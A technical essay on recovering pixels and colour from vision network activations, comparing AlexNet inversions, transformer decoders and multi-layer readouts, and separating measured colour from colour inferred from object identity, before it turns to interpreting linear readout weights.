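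### Why two inversions of AlexNet disagree about colour

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reached a different result for what is nearly the same network. They started from random noise and adjusted the image x until its activations Φ(x) resembled those of the original, Φ₀. In simplified form, they minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

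where R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The convolutional layers gave photographically faithful images that became fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar to those in the original but not identical. In images recovered from a photograph of a flamingo, parts of the bird appeared several times, in different places and sizes. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that these images are sharper than their own but that, in the higher layers, the original colours and positions are completely lost.

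| AlexNet layer | Activations | Decoder trained on pixel error (Dosovitskiy and Brox) | Search for matching activations (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Mismatch in activations after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 to conv4 | 43,264 to 69,984 | Very similar, slowly losing fine detail | Faithful, increasingly fuzzy | 14.0% to 20.3% |
| conv5 | 9,216 | Similar, with less detail | Faithful but fuzzy | 19.0% |
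| fc6 | 4,096 | About twice the error of conv5 | Similar parts, rearranged | 18.7% |
| fc7 | 4,096 | Blurred, with colour and rough position | Similar parts, rearranged | 15.5% |
| fc8 | 1,000 | Blurred, with colour and rough position | Some parts still identifiable | 8.5% |

The last column gives the distance between the activations of the recovered image and those of the original, as a percentage of the typical distance between two images' activations. The activations match most closely at fc8, where the recovered images resemble the originals least. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that a much weaker penalty R still gave very accurate matches, but the recovered images barely looked natural. A close match therefore shows that the search worked, but it is a poor measure of how similar the two images are.

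Both groups also inverted HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in an image, and compared their results with an earlier method, HOGgles. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search matched the HOG features much more closely than HOGgles did, with a mismatch of 28% against 66%. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured pixel error on other test images and found that the search did slightly worse than HOGgles, at 0.63 against 0.61, while their own decoder scored 0.24.

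The same difference can explain the disagreement about colour. If repainting a car from red to green moved its fc8 activations by 5% of the typical distance between images, a search that ends with a mismatch of 8.5% could stop at either colour. A decoder trained on pixel error can give that small shift a large weight and recover the colour, as long as the shift is consistent across images. The penalty R may also have weakened the colours, because Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised abrupt changes 100 times as strongly for conv5 and later layers as for the first layers.

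The two findings are compatible because AlexNet's late activations change little with colour and position, but enough for a trained decoder to recover both approximately. The decoder's result is more relevant to a pixel readout, because R² also measures pixel error. Kun He and colleagues failed to recover outlines from the last pooling layer of VGG-19, but they too used a search, so their result is weaker evidence about what a pixel readout could recover.

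Mahendran and Vedaldi's method shows more about which channels respond to colour. AlexNet's early layers have two groups of channels that do not exchange information. Images reconstructed with this method from one group contained mainly coarse colour, and those from the other contained fine variations in brightness. This is another reason to score luminance and chroma separately at each depth, since fine detail may be available for only one of them.

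### Recovery from noisy activations

A search can be very robust to inaccurate activations. Onoo and colleagues used one to recover images from noisy activations of VGG19, another convolutional network. Some images recovered from its lower and middle layers were near-perfect even when the correlation between noisy and clean activations was only 0.2. Recovery from the higher layers was less robust to noise.

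Onoo and colleagues define an image's "representation size" as the largest disturbance that still allows accurate recovery. It was larger for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it got wrong, especially in late layers, although they compared only eight of each. It was zero for images of random pixels. The search may account for part of that last difference, because it generated images with a small convolutional network to suppress fine noise. They repeated their main experiment without that network and still found that recovery was robust.

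They attribute the robustness to redundancy, because a layer has many more activations than it needs to describe a natural image. Redundancy would help a linear readout too. If 100 channels carried the same colour value with independent noise, averaging them would reduce the noise variance to a hundredth. But a search also considers only activations that some image can produce, and most random noise takes the activations outside that set. A linear readout has no such constraint, so it might fail at noise levels where the search succeeds.

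Recovery was also robust in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP. Both are vision transformers, the type of network used in most recent work on reconstruction.

### Decoding frozen vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and represents each one by a vector called a token. Every layer updates each token using the others, and the grid of tokens stays the same size throughout. With 16-pixel patches and 768 channels, a 224×224 image gives 14×14×768 = 150,528 activations per layer, the same as the number of colour values in the image. A transformer's deeper layers are therefore not forced to discard detail by a shrinking grid, as ResNet-50's are.

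How much the last layer keeps depends partly on what the network learned to do. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two transformers with the same architecture, in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and keep its features consistent across different views. The researchers froze both networks, scaled every token of the last layer to length 1 and trained decoders on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error.

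A reconstruction's score is the similarity between its vector and the original image's, both computed by CLIP or SigLIP2. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes from 224 to 512 pixels, whichever network was used for scoring, with p-values of at most 0.0002.

With 1,000 images per test, even a small difference can give a tiny p-value, so these figures show that the advantage is consistent but not how large it is. The scores also rely on another network to judge similarity, and that network may be insensitive to small colour errors. The models differed in training data as well as objective, since SigLIP learned from English captions and SigLIP2 from captions in many languages. Still, like the comparison between AlexNet and its autoencoder, the result suggests that an objective involving the image itself preserves more of it. Allakhverdov and colleagues left convolutional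 networks to future work.

In related work on image generation, *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) paired frozen transformers with trained decoders and measured reconstruction FID. This score uses another network's features to compare the statistics of all reconstructions with those of all originals, and lower is better. It was 0.49 for DINOv2, 0.53 for SigLIP2 and 0.16 for MAE, which had learned to fill in hidden patches. A widely used autoencoder built for reconstruction scored 0.62.

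These figures are a poor measure of how accurately individual pixels are recovered. FID does not compare each reconstruction with its own original, so invented grass with the right texture can score as well as the real grass. Zheng and colleagues also trained their decoders with a loss that combines absolute pixel error, perceptual similarity and a term that rewards realistic images. Their reconstructions are therefore sharp where an expected pre-image would be blurred, so the sharpness is not evidence that the activations determined the detail.

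*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reports pixel errors for decoders of this kind. The mean squared error was 0.0133 for DINOv2 and 0.0113 for its successor, DINOv3. If colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25, these errors correspond to R² values of about 0.79 and 0.82.

The paper also shows that some information about the image lies outside the patch grid. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not belong to any patch. Giving DINOv2's registers to the decoder along with the patches raised PSNR by 0.31 decibels on one set of unfamiliar photographs and 0.17 on another, or about 7% and 4% less squared error. A readout that uses only the activations at each pixel's location would miss this information.

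### Combining shallow and deep layers

Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the recent experiment closest to a multi-layer readout in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*. They froze a 24-layer version of DINOv3 and gave the decoder the sum of the last K layers at each patch. Reconstruction improved steadily as K grew. PSNR rose from 18.9 decibels for a standard representation autoencoder, which uses only the final layer, to 27.0 for the sum of 23 layers, reducing squared error by a factor of about 6.5. With the same assumption about the spread of colours, R² would rise from about 0.80 to 0.97.

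A sum of layers is closely related to a hypercolumn. If z_l is the vector from layer l, then

w · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) = w · z₁ + w · z₂ + … + w · z_K

A linear readout of the sum is therefore a linear readout of the hypercolumn with the same weights for every layer. Singh and colleagues also concatenated the layers and compressed the result with a fixed random matrix. With eight layers, the reconstruction FID was 0.268, almost the same as the 0.264 for the sum. A linear readout of the full hypercolumn can use any weights for each layer, so with enough training data it should do at least as well as a linear readout of either compressed version. But Singh and colleagues used a transformer as the decoder, so their scores do not measure how well any linear readout would do.

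*Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result can depend strongly on the decoder. It used the same DINOv3 network and compared decoders trained on the average of all 23 layers, on the average of seven (every second layer from the 11th to the 23rd), and on averages of randomly chosen layers. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

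| Layers given to the decoder | Trained on all 23 | Trained on seven | Trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 27.04 | 18.37 | 27.52 |
| Seven, from the 11th to the 23rd | 12.51 | 22.58 | 23.77 |
| The 11th alone | 14.31 | 17.50 | 25.13 |

From the 11th layer alone, the decoder trained on all layers scored 14.31 and the one trained on random subsets scored 25.13. The subset-trained decoder's squared error was about 12 times smaller on the same activations, so the other decoder's low score was due to the decoder itself and not to missing information. The difference is smaller among the decoders tested on the layers they were trained for, and part of it may be because the first two of these were trained with added noise and the third was not.

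In the third column, averaging the 11th layer with six deeper layers also gave a worse result (23.77) than using the 11th layer alone (25.13). Averaging mixes detail from the 11th layer with activations that carry less detail. A hypercolumn avoids this by keeping the layers separate, so a readout can give the less useful ones small weights.

To find out which layers mattered most, Du and colleagues added them one at a time in random orders and recorded each layer's average gain in PSNR. The five shallowest layers contributed the most. Removing a single shallow layer from the full average lowered the standard decoder's PSNR by up to 3 decibels, which doubles the squared error, but lowered it by less than 0.5 decibels for a decoder trained on random subsets of layers. Most of the large drop therefore came from the standard decoder's sensitivity to a missing layer, since the remaining layers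 held nearly the same information. For the same reason, a study that leaves layers out of a pixel readout should refit the readout after each removal.

### From non-linear decoders to a linear readout

For any prediction g(φ) that depends only on the activations, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖x − g(φ)‖² = E‖x − f(φ)‖² + E‖f(φ) − g(φ)‖²

where f(φ) is again the expected pre-image. The first part is what the activations leave undetermined. The second is the readout's own failure to match the best prediction. A good decoder puts an upper limit on the first part, but it says nothing about how large the second part is for a linear readout.

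Suppose a decoder leaves 5% of the colour variance unexplained and a linear readout of the same layer leaves 20%. The layer's activations then leave at most 5% undetermined, so the linear readout missed at least 15% that they do determine. If both methods leave 20%, the activations might lack that information, or both methods might have missed it. This comparison requires both methods to use the same images and target size, and to measure squared error in the same way. Razavian et al. and Dosovitskiy and Brox both started from fc6, but they measured different errors on images of different sizes, so their results cannot be compared this way.

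A linear readout can fall short partly because it is restricted to one location. AlexNet's conv5 outputs a 6×6 grid, so a readout that shares its weights across pixels could produce only 36 values per colour. Given the ImageNet spectrum, those values can capture at most about 45% of the variance within an image. Yet Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced images from conv5 that looked much like the photographs. The 256 channels at each grid position must therefore describe some of the layout within their part of the image. A linear block readout, with separate weights for each pixel in a block, could recover some of that layout.

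Dosovitskiy and Brox mixed the activations of two photographs and decoded the result. For conv5 they got a simple overlay of the two images, which is what a linear decoder would give. For fc6, one image gradually changed shape into the other, which a linear decoder cannot produce. The relation between activations and pixels may therefore be closer to linear at conv5 than at fc6. The evidence is indirect, because mixed activations are unlike those the decoders were trained on. The decoders also differed, since the one for fc6 began with fully connected layers and the one for conv5 with convolutional layers.

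The results for transformers apply only partly to convolutional networks. They show that shallow layers can contribute most of the detail even when every layer has the same grid. In ResNet-50 the early layers also have finer grids, so their advantage in an all-layer readout should be larger. A high all-layer score could therefore occur whether the late layers preserve almost nothing about individual pixels or preserve a great deal in a form the readout cannot use. Telling these cases apart would require training a linear readout, a block readout and a non-linear decoder on each stage of ResNet-50, all with squared error, and testing them on the same images.

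## Colour carried from the pixel and colour guessed from context

A readout can correctly predict yellow at a pixel on a banana because the activations still carry the yellow that the network received at that pixel. It can also do so when the activations signal only that the pixel belongs to a banana, if it has learned that bananas are usually yellow. Painting the banana blue distinguishes these cases, because the prediction turns blue if the activations carry the measured colour and stays yellow if they signal only the object.

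Ordinary test photographs contain almost no blue bananas, so both kinds of readout can score well on them. The law of total variance gives the most that guessing can achieve. If c is a pixel's colour and o is the kind of object or surface it belongs to, then

Var(c) = Var(E[c | o]) + E[Var(c | o)]

The total variance in colour is the variance between the usual colours of different objects plus the variance among objects of the same kind. If the first part made up 80% of the total, a readout that recognised every object but had no access to its actual colour would have an R² of 0.8.

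Vision scientists call an object's usual colour its "memory color" when people agree on it. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) collected 109 types of object with such a colour, keeping a type only if at least 8 of 11 annotators chose the same colour for it. Cars and clothes have no such colour, so guessing their colour should work much less well.

### Colour from greyscale photographs

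Colourisation shows that a network can guess colour from context, because a greyscale input contains no hue to carry through. Larsson and colleagues averaged the red, green and blue of each photograph into the single channel that their version of VGG-16 takes as input. They fed the 12,417-channel hypercolumn at each pixel into a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and from this predicted two 32-bin histograms, one for hue and one for the strength of the colour. To get a single colour, they took the median strength and the average hue, and weakened the colour wherever the hue histogram was too spread out to indicate a clear hue.

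On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, this gave an average PSNR of 24.94 decibels, compared with 23.27 for leaving the images grey. If colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25, these correspond to R² values of about 0.95 and 0.92. Both scores come mostly from the brightness, which the system is given. The average error in the two colour coordinates fell by only 12%, from 0.333 to 0.293.

Larsson and colleagues also trained versions with fewer layers in the hypercolumn, and tested them on another 1,000 photographs:

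| Layers in the hypercolumn | Average colour error | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| No colourisation | 0.343 | 22.98 |
| Input to fc7 (all) | 0.299 | 24.45 |
| Input to the end of conv5 | 0.306 | 24.13 |
| Start of conv4 to fc7 | 0.302 | 24.45 |
| Start of conv5 to fc7 | 0.307 | 24.38 |
| fc7 alone | 0.324 | 24.19 |

Experiments with transformers showed that shallow layers tend to contribute the most detail when the input is in colour. Guessed colour depends more on the layers that help to recognise objects. The layers from conv5 onwards achieve about 80% of the full system's reduction in colour error. Consistent with this, the system left an upside-down face partly grey, which Larsson and colleagues attribute to its failure to recognise the face.

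Larsson and colleagues used a hidden layer and did not freeze the backbone. Their scores therefore show that hypercolumns can support good colour guesses, but they don't measure how well a linear readout could guess colour from a frozen classifier.

### Why guessed colours turn grey

Least squares averages several plausible colours into a dull one, as with the car that could be red or blue. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) suggest that this may explain why earlier colourisation systems produced greyish results. They use the Lab colour space, in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow.

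Zhang and colleagues divided the plane of a and b into 313 colours and predicted a probability for each, instead of using least squares. They gave rare colours more weight in training because dull pixels are orders of magnitude more common than saturated ones. To turn the probabilities into one colour, they raised each to the power 1/0.38, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them to take a weighted average of the colours. If a jumper has a 60% chance of an a value of 50 and a 40% chance of −50, the plain average is 10 and theirs is about 24. Their method gives more vivid colours than the plain average without always choosing the most likely colour.

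They then showed people a real photograph beside a recoloured one, each for a second, and asked which was fake. People picked the wrong one in 32% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The error rate was 21% when the same network was trained with least squares. It was 27% for the system of Larsson and colleagues, which was not significantly different from 32%.

Vividness did not make the colours more accurate, however. The full method scored 89.5% for closeness to the true colours, least squares 91.2%, and plain grey 89.1%. When Zhang and colleagues weighted rare colours more heavily, the scores were 67.3%, 64.4% and 58.0%, respectively. Scoring a pixel readout's chroma over all pixels has the same problem, because the result depends heavily on walls, roads and clouds. A separate score for saturated pixels would help.

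Current work still faces this ambiguity. *In-Token Learning for High-Fidelity Image Restoration via Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a PSNR of 22.8 decibels on one set of photographs, against 21.9 for the best earlier system tested. Its system also produced the least vivid colours of the five compared, with a colourfulness score of 29 against 49 for that earlier system. *MCIQA-2K* (2026), a benchmark for judging colourised images, still includes the 2016 model by Zhang and colleagues among its five systems. The outputs of these five range from muted colours to vivid ones that are implausible for the object.

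### Guesses in image decoders

Decoders that reconstruct whole images also learn to guess colour. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed three hand-designed descriptors, HOG, SIFT and LBP, from greyscale images and trained decoders to reconstruct the colour originals from them. The normalised errors were 0.28 for SIFT and 0.38 for LBP, somewhat higher than for HOG. Sky, sea, grass and trees often came out in the right colours. The decoders left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour, and all three usually produced the same colours as one another.

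The colours they recovered from AlexNet's late layers could therefore be partly guesses too. The apple they had recoloured blue is better evidence that colour was measured, because a guess based on ordinary apples would not have been blue. But one photograph does not show how much of the colour in other reconstructions was guessed.

Allakhverdov and colleagues later found that a linear map can do much of the guessing. They fitted a matrix A that turns a frozen transformer's activations for a greyscale photograph into its activations for the colour version. When they decoded the result, skin, trees, grass and sky had plausible colours. If a linear readout W works on the colour activations, then

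Wᵀh_colour ≈ WᵀA h_grey

so WᵀA is a linear readout that predicts colour from the greyscale activations. The relation is only approximate, because they rescaled the vectors after applying A. They also showed examples rather than measuring accuracy. Still, a readout does not need a hidden layer to learn that grass is green.

The same experiments show that the transformer also carries colour measured from the pixels. Another matrix, fitted on 1,024 images, swapped red and blue in the images decoded from new photographs. The results closely matched what the decoder produced from photographs whose red and blue channels had actually been swapped. If the activations had encoded only the objects, swapping the channels would have barely changed the activations.

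### Usual colours, layer by layer

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* measures how well a linear classifier can identify an object's usual colour from a greyscale image. Its data set has up to five images of each of 708 kinds of object, and covers ten colours: black, blue, brown, grey, green, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. The researchers removed the colour from each image and then equalised its histogram, which spreads the brightness values over the full range. This makes brightness a weaker clue to colour, since a pale object is probably white or yellow.

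Researchers averaged the activations over all patches at each layer of five frozen vision transformers and fitted a classifier to predict an object's colour from these averages. They tested it only on kinds of objects that were missing from the training set. The classifier therefore could not learn that bananas are yellow from other pictures of bananas, and had to rely on something bananas share with other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils.

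| Network | Best accuracy in greyscale | Best accuracy in colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.5% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 76.6% |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| ViT-MAE | 40.3% | 75.6% |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 77.3% |

Always answering "white", the most common colour, would score 14%. The greyscale results are well above that but far below the results in colour. Accuracy rose with network size across four DINOv2 models, from 41.8% to 48.0%. Without histogram equalisation, accuracy was about 4 to 5 points higher at every size, so simple brightness clues helped.

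In most networks, colour accuracy improved from the early to the middle layers. It then fell in the last layers of ViT-MAE and, to a lesser extent, SigLIP and DINOv2. A second classifier, trained to name the object, became more accurate with depth in all five networks. The two classifiers generally did well in the same layers, most clearly in CLIP and DINOv2, but in some networks colour accuracy peaked earlier.

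A further test compared the two classifiers' predictions for the same image. If the object classifier labels a lemon as a banana and the colour classifier predicts "yellow", the predictions agree, because bananas are yellow. In the later layers of every network except ViT-MAE, they agreed for about 55% to 65% of the objects. This is good evidence that the colour predictions often depend on how the network identifies the object. The disagreements suggest that the colour classifier also uses other clues, such as texture or material.

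Networks trained further as part of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, provide more evidence that the link is partial. In the version of CLIP inside one such model, mPLUG-Owl, the best object accuracy fell from 64.4% to 7.0%, while colour accuracy fell only from 43.0% to 30.8%. In the version inside Molmo, object accuracy fell from 65.0% to 26.2% and colour accuracy from 43.9% to 36.8%. SigLIP's accuracy changed little inside a third model, PaliGemma. Much of the accuracy lost in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl returned in later parts of the full model, so the information had probably become harder to extract linearly rather than disappeared.

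The study shows that a linear readout can pick up an object's usual colour, even for kinds of object absent from its training data. It does not establish how much a pixel readout would rely on context to predict colour, because all five networks are transformers, the classifiers used one averaged vector per image, and choosing among ten colours is much coarser than predicting RGB values.

### Why a stack of layers hides the guess

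The fit for a multi-layer readout can give weight to late-layer activations that reflect colour guessed from context, even though the early channels plainly carry the pixel's colour. This is easier to overlook than with a single late layer, because the early channels seem enough to explain a high score.

Suppose a chroma value y is the sum of the usual value for that kind of object, g, and an independent deviation d. Let g have a variance of 0.8 and d a variance of 0.2. A late channel gives g exactly. An early channel gives y plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1, because its filter mixes in neighbouring pixels. The best linear prediction is then

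ŷ = ⅔ · early + ⅓ · late

On ordinary photographs, R² is 0.91 with the early channel alone, 0.80 with the late channel alone, and 0.93 with both. Adding the late channel improves the score because the usual colour is a good guess wherever the early channel is noisy. The late channel carries none of the deviation d, so the improvement doesn't show that it carries colour detail missing from the early channel.

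For the blue banana, this readout predicts a colour two-thirds of the way from yellow to blue. Because a linear readout uses the same weights everywhere, the pull towards yellow remains even in the middle of the banana, where all the neighbouring pixels are blue and the early channel is accurate. The pull is smaller when the early channels have less noise, so VGG-16, with its small first filters and full-size first feature map, should show less of it than ResNet-50.

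### Controls for a pixel readout

Three changes to the test images can separate measured colour from guessed colour. The table gives the two extreme outcomes for a readout fitted only on ordinary colour photographs.

| Test image | Activations carry the pixel's colour | Activations signal only the object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yellow banana | Yellow | Yellow |
| Greyscale banana | Grey | Yellow |
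| Whole photograph with its hues rotated | Prediction rotates too | Prediction stays the same |
| Banana alone painted blue | Blue | Yellow |

Another test gives the network greyscale images but keeps the original colours as targets. Chroma needs its own score because the conversion preserves brightness. The existing readout can be tested on the greyscale activations, and a new one can be fitted to them to measure how much colour can be guessed. Suppose chroma R² is 0.8 with colour input and 0.3 for the new greyscale readout. Context can then explain at least 30% of the variance in chroma, but the original readout may not have guessed that share, because measured colour could explain the same variance. The 0.3 may also be too low, since a network trained on colour photographs recognises objects less well in greyscale.

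Research on monkeys suggests a stricter test. *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* trained a classifier on brain activity recorded while monkeys looked at red, green and yellow stripes, then tested it on their responses to greyscale fruit and vegetables. In several visual areas, the classifier identified the usual colour significantly more often than chance. Because the stripes depicted no objects, it could not have learned from them that bananas are usually yellow. One could likewise fit a pixel readout only on coloured patterns. If it then predicted yellow for a greyscale banana, the network itself would have to associate bananas with yellow and encode that colour in much the same way as one present in the image.

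**Rotated hues.** Rotating every hue in the image by the same angle keeps the shapes and changes the colours. If y and y′ are the true colours before and after, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the predictions, the share of the change that the readout follows is

s = Σ (ŷ′ − ŷ)·(y′ − y) / Σ ‖y′ − y‖²

An s of 1 means the predictions follow the change fully, and 0 means they ignore it. For example, a half-turn takes a banana from (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.9). If the prediction is exact for the first colour and (0.41, 0.45, 0.69) for the second, s is 0.7. The readout might be mixing the measured colour with the object's usual one, but the ridge penalty could also have weakened all saturated colours. Testing the same colours on plain patches would help tell these explanations apart, because a plain patch has no usual colour.

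This half-turn also lowers the average of the three colour values from 0.63 to 0.47, so part of the change is in brightness. Keeping the average fixed would require a blue value of 1.07, which is outside the possible range. Smaller rotations or less saturated images avoid the problem.

In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) ran hue-rotated images through several frozen networks, including ResNet-50. The activations followed a regular pattern as the hue rotated, so they were responding to measured colour. An untrained network showed the pattern at least as strongly, so training was not its main source.

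Sun then fitted one linear map to imitate a hue rotation inside the network. A score of 1 means that the map had the same effect on later processing as recolouring the image, and 0 means that it did no better than leaving the activations alone. Across four depths of ResNet-50, the scores were 0.602, 0.588, 0.464 and 0.099. Scores for maps that imitated blurring fell similarly, so the decline is not specific to colour. It happens partly because the effect of a hue change on the activations depends on what the image shows. A late-layer readout could therefore have a low s even though the layer responds to the new colour. A non-linear readout would be a useful check.

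**Objects in unusual colours.** Rotating the colours of a whole image changes the sky and grass along with the banana, so a readout could predict the banana's new colour by combining its usual colour with the overall tint of the scene. Recolouring only the banana removes this clue. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) made images of this kind, such as a blue strawberry, by asking a vision-language model for an object's likely colours and then picking from the common colours least likely for that object. It avoided pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as red and orange. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used 469 of these images to ask models both what colour an object is "here" and what colour it is "usually".

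A pixel readout can be scored against the same two answers, the painted colour and the object's usual colour. The predictions are mostly measured colour if they are closer to the first, and mostly inferred from context if they are closer to the second. A prediction close to neither is harder to interpret. The network may no longer recognise a blue banana as a banana, in which case its activations may reflect the usual colour of some other object. Running the test on each layer separately, as well as on the full stack, would show which layers any guess comes from.

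The canonical-colour study used these images to check its greyscale conversion. Once the images were grey, its classifiers could not recover the painted colour, but they could still predict the usual colour about equally well from the ordinary and recoloured versions. This confirms that the greyscale control removes measured colour but still allows colour to be guessed.

### Orange, brown and perceived colour

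Measured colour here means the RGB values in the image file, which can differ from the colour people see. A circle with the values (0.6, 0.35, 0.1) can look orange on a black background and brown on a white one. Knowing what an object is may also affect the colour people see. According to *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect*, people asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey make it slightly blue, as though true grey looked yellowish to them. Researchers dispute whether this is a change in perception or in judgement. *Memory color influences conscious object perception* reports evidence for a change in perception. When an object's typical and opposite colours competed for awareness, the 24 people tested were more likely to see the typical one.

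A pixel readout cannot detect any of this, because its target is the same RGB value whether the circle looks orange or brown. Doran (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks, Illumination and Contextual Colors*, tested perceived colour more directly. For this master's thesis, he viewed 1,517 combinations of circle and background and labelled each circle orange, brown, neither or both. His labels changed from orange to brown roughly where the background was 50% brighter than the circle.

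Doran then drew the circles in 28 sizes and 14 positions, making 392 versions of the data set. For each version, he left out the few circles labelled "both" and retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, a linear classifier that receives one averaged vector for the whole image. Accuracy averaged 0.81, compared with 0.977 on a matching task with red, green and neither. The smaller ResNet-18 averaged 0.81 and 0.967 on the same two tasks.

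Doran suggests that the final layer may hold less information for separating orange from brown than red from green. His comparison is weak evidence for this because the tasks were not equally hard. The red, green and "neither" classes had gaps of about ten degrees of hue between them, so they contained no borderline cases. Many of the orange and brown labels were hard for him to decide, and they came from one person whose idea of the two colours had shifted during a trial run. Doran also warns that the red–green data might be easy for some accidental reason, and that a non-linear classifier might do better on orange and brown.

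The score of 0.81 is also weak evidence that the network takes the background into account. About 60% of the examples were "neither", so always giving that answer would score about 0.6. A linear model given only the raw colour values of the circle and background scored 0.736, and still scored 0.717 without the background. Most of the task is therefore telling orange and brown apart from other colours, which does not require the background.

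A better test would use pairs of images with identical circles, changing only the background so that one circle looks orange and the other brown. The label would then depend only on the background. In the first layer of ResNet-50, a unit near the centre of a large circle would respond identically to both images, because its 7×7 patch contains none of the background, but units in later layers might respond differently. If a linear classifier could tell the two images in each pair apart at some layer, and a pixel readout from that layer still predicted the same RGB value for both circles, the layer would contain both the measured colour and information about how the colour looks in context.

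## What the readout's weights say about individual features

A fitted pixel readout has three weights for every channel, one each for red, green and blue. These weights describe how to combine the channels into a prediction, and a channel can get a large weight without containing any colour information. A channel with weights of (0.10, −0.04, −0.04) therefore does not necessarily detect red, even though the predicted image is a sum of tinted pictures, one per channel.

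### Drawing the contributions

With standardised channels, the prediction at pixel p is

ŷ(p) = b + Σ_j w_j z_j(p)

where z_j(p) is the resized activation of channel j in standard deviations from its mean, w_j holds the channel's three weights, and b is the mean colour of the training pixels. The term w_j z_j(p) is the channel's contribution at that pixel, and computing it at every pixel gives a contribution map. Adding up the maps of all channels in a layer gives one map for the layer.

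The channel with weights of (0.10, −0.04, −0.04) adds (0.20, −0.08, −0.08) where its activation is two standard deviations above the mean, which makes the prediction redder. Where its activation is one standard deviation below the mean, it adds (−0.10, 0.04, 0.04), which shifts the prediction towards cyan. To display negative values like these, one can add a mid-grey of 0.5 to the whole contribution map. All the maps need the same scale, because stretching each one to the full range would make a contribution of 0.001 look as strong as one of 0.3.

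The maps record the readout's arithmetic exactly. They can show that a car's outline comes from the first convolution, that the last stage adds only a broad tint, or that a strange strip along the border comes from a few channels affected by padding. They are a much less reliable guide to what a channel encodes, because detail in one map may cancel detail in another. One sign of such cancellation is that the maps' variances add up to far more than the variance of the predicted image.

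### A large weight on a channel without colour

Let y be a pixel's chroma on an axis from green to red, and n its luminance. Suppose the two are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One channel outputs x₁ = y + n and another outputs x₂ = n. The best readout of chroma is x₁ − x₂, which is exactly y. Its weights are 1 and −1. Although x₂ is independent of chroma, its weight is as large in magnitude as that of x₁ because subtracting x₂ removes the luminance from x₁.

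The contribution map of x₂ would be a detailed negative of the photograph's luminance, shown in red and green. That detail would not appear in the prediction, because the map of x₁ contains it with the opposite sign. The two maps have variances of 2 and 1, and their sum has a variance of 1.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same example for brain recordings, where x₂ might be a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. In another example, two experimental conditions differ in the mean of only one channel, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83, for the informative channel alone, to 0.92.

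Their correction reverses the direction of the model. A readout predicts the colour from the channels, whereas a forward model predicts each channel from the colour. Haufe and colleagues call the forward model's coefficients the activation pattern, and prove that it follows from the weights:

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŷ⁻¹

Here Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the channels, W holds the weights, and Σ_ŷ is the covariance matrix of the predictions. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so

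Σ_x w = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0)

The prediction has a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). When chroma rises by one unit, x₁ rises by one unit and x₂ does not change.

The term Σ_ŷ⁻¹ makes a large difference when the targets are red, green and blue. Suppose the three colours each have a variance of 1, any two have a correlation of 0.9, and the readout is accurate. A channel that outputs red minus green has covariances of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 with the three colours, which look negligible. A channel that outputs red alone has covariances of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so it seems to encode something close to grey. Multiplying by Σ_ŷ⁻¹ gives the correct descriptions, (1, −1, 0) for the first channel and (1, 0, 0) for the second.

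The pattern of weights shows only an association between channels and colours. A channel that detects grass texture will have a positive coefficient for green even if it doesn't respond to colour directly, because grass is usually green.

### Correlated channels, the ridge penalty and scale

Suppose two channels both output exactly y, the colour value being predicted. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict equally well, so least squares doesn't determine which pair to use. Ridge regression splits the weight evenly, because that minimises the sum of the squared weights (0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0²). With 100 identical channels, each gets a weight of about 0.01. If we ranked channels by weight, all 100 would fall below a channel with a weight of 0.05, although each of them alone predicts the colour perfectly.

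The penalty does not remove the misleading weight on x₂ either. If κ is the penalty λ divided by the number of training examples, the ridge weights are

w = (Σ_x + κI)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

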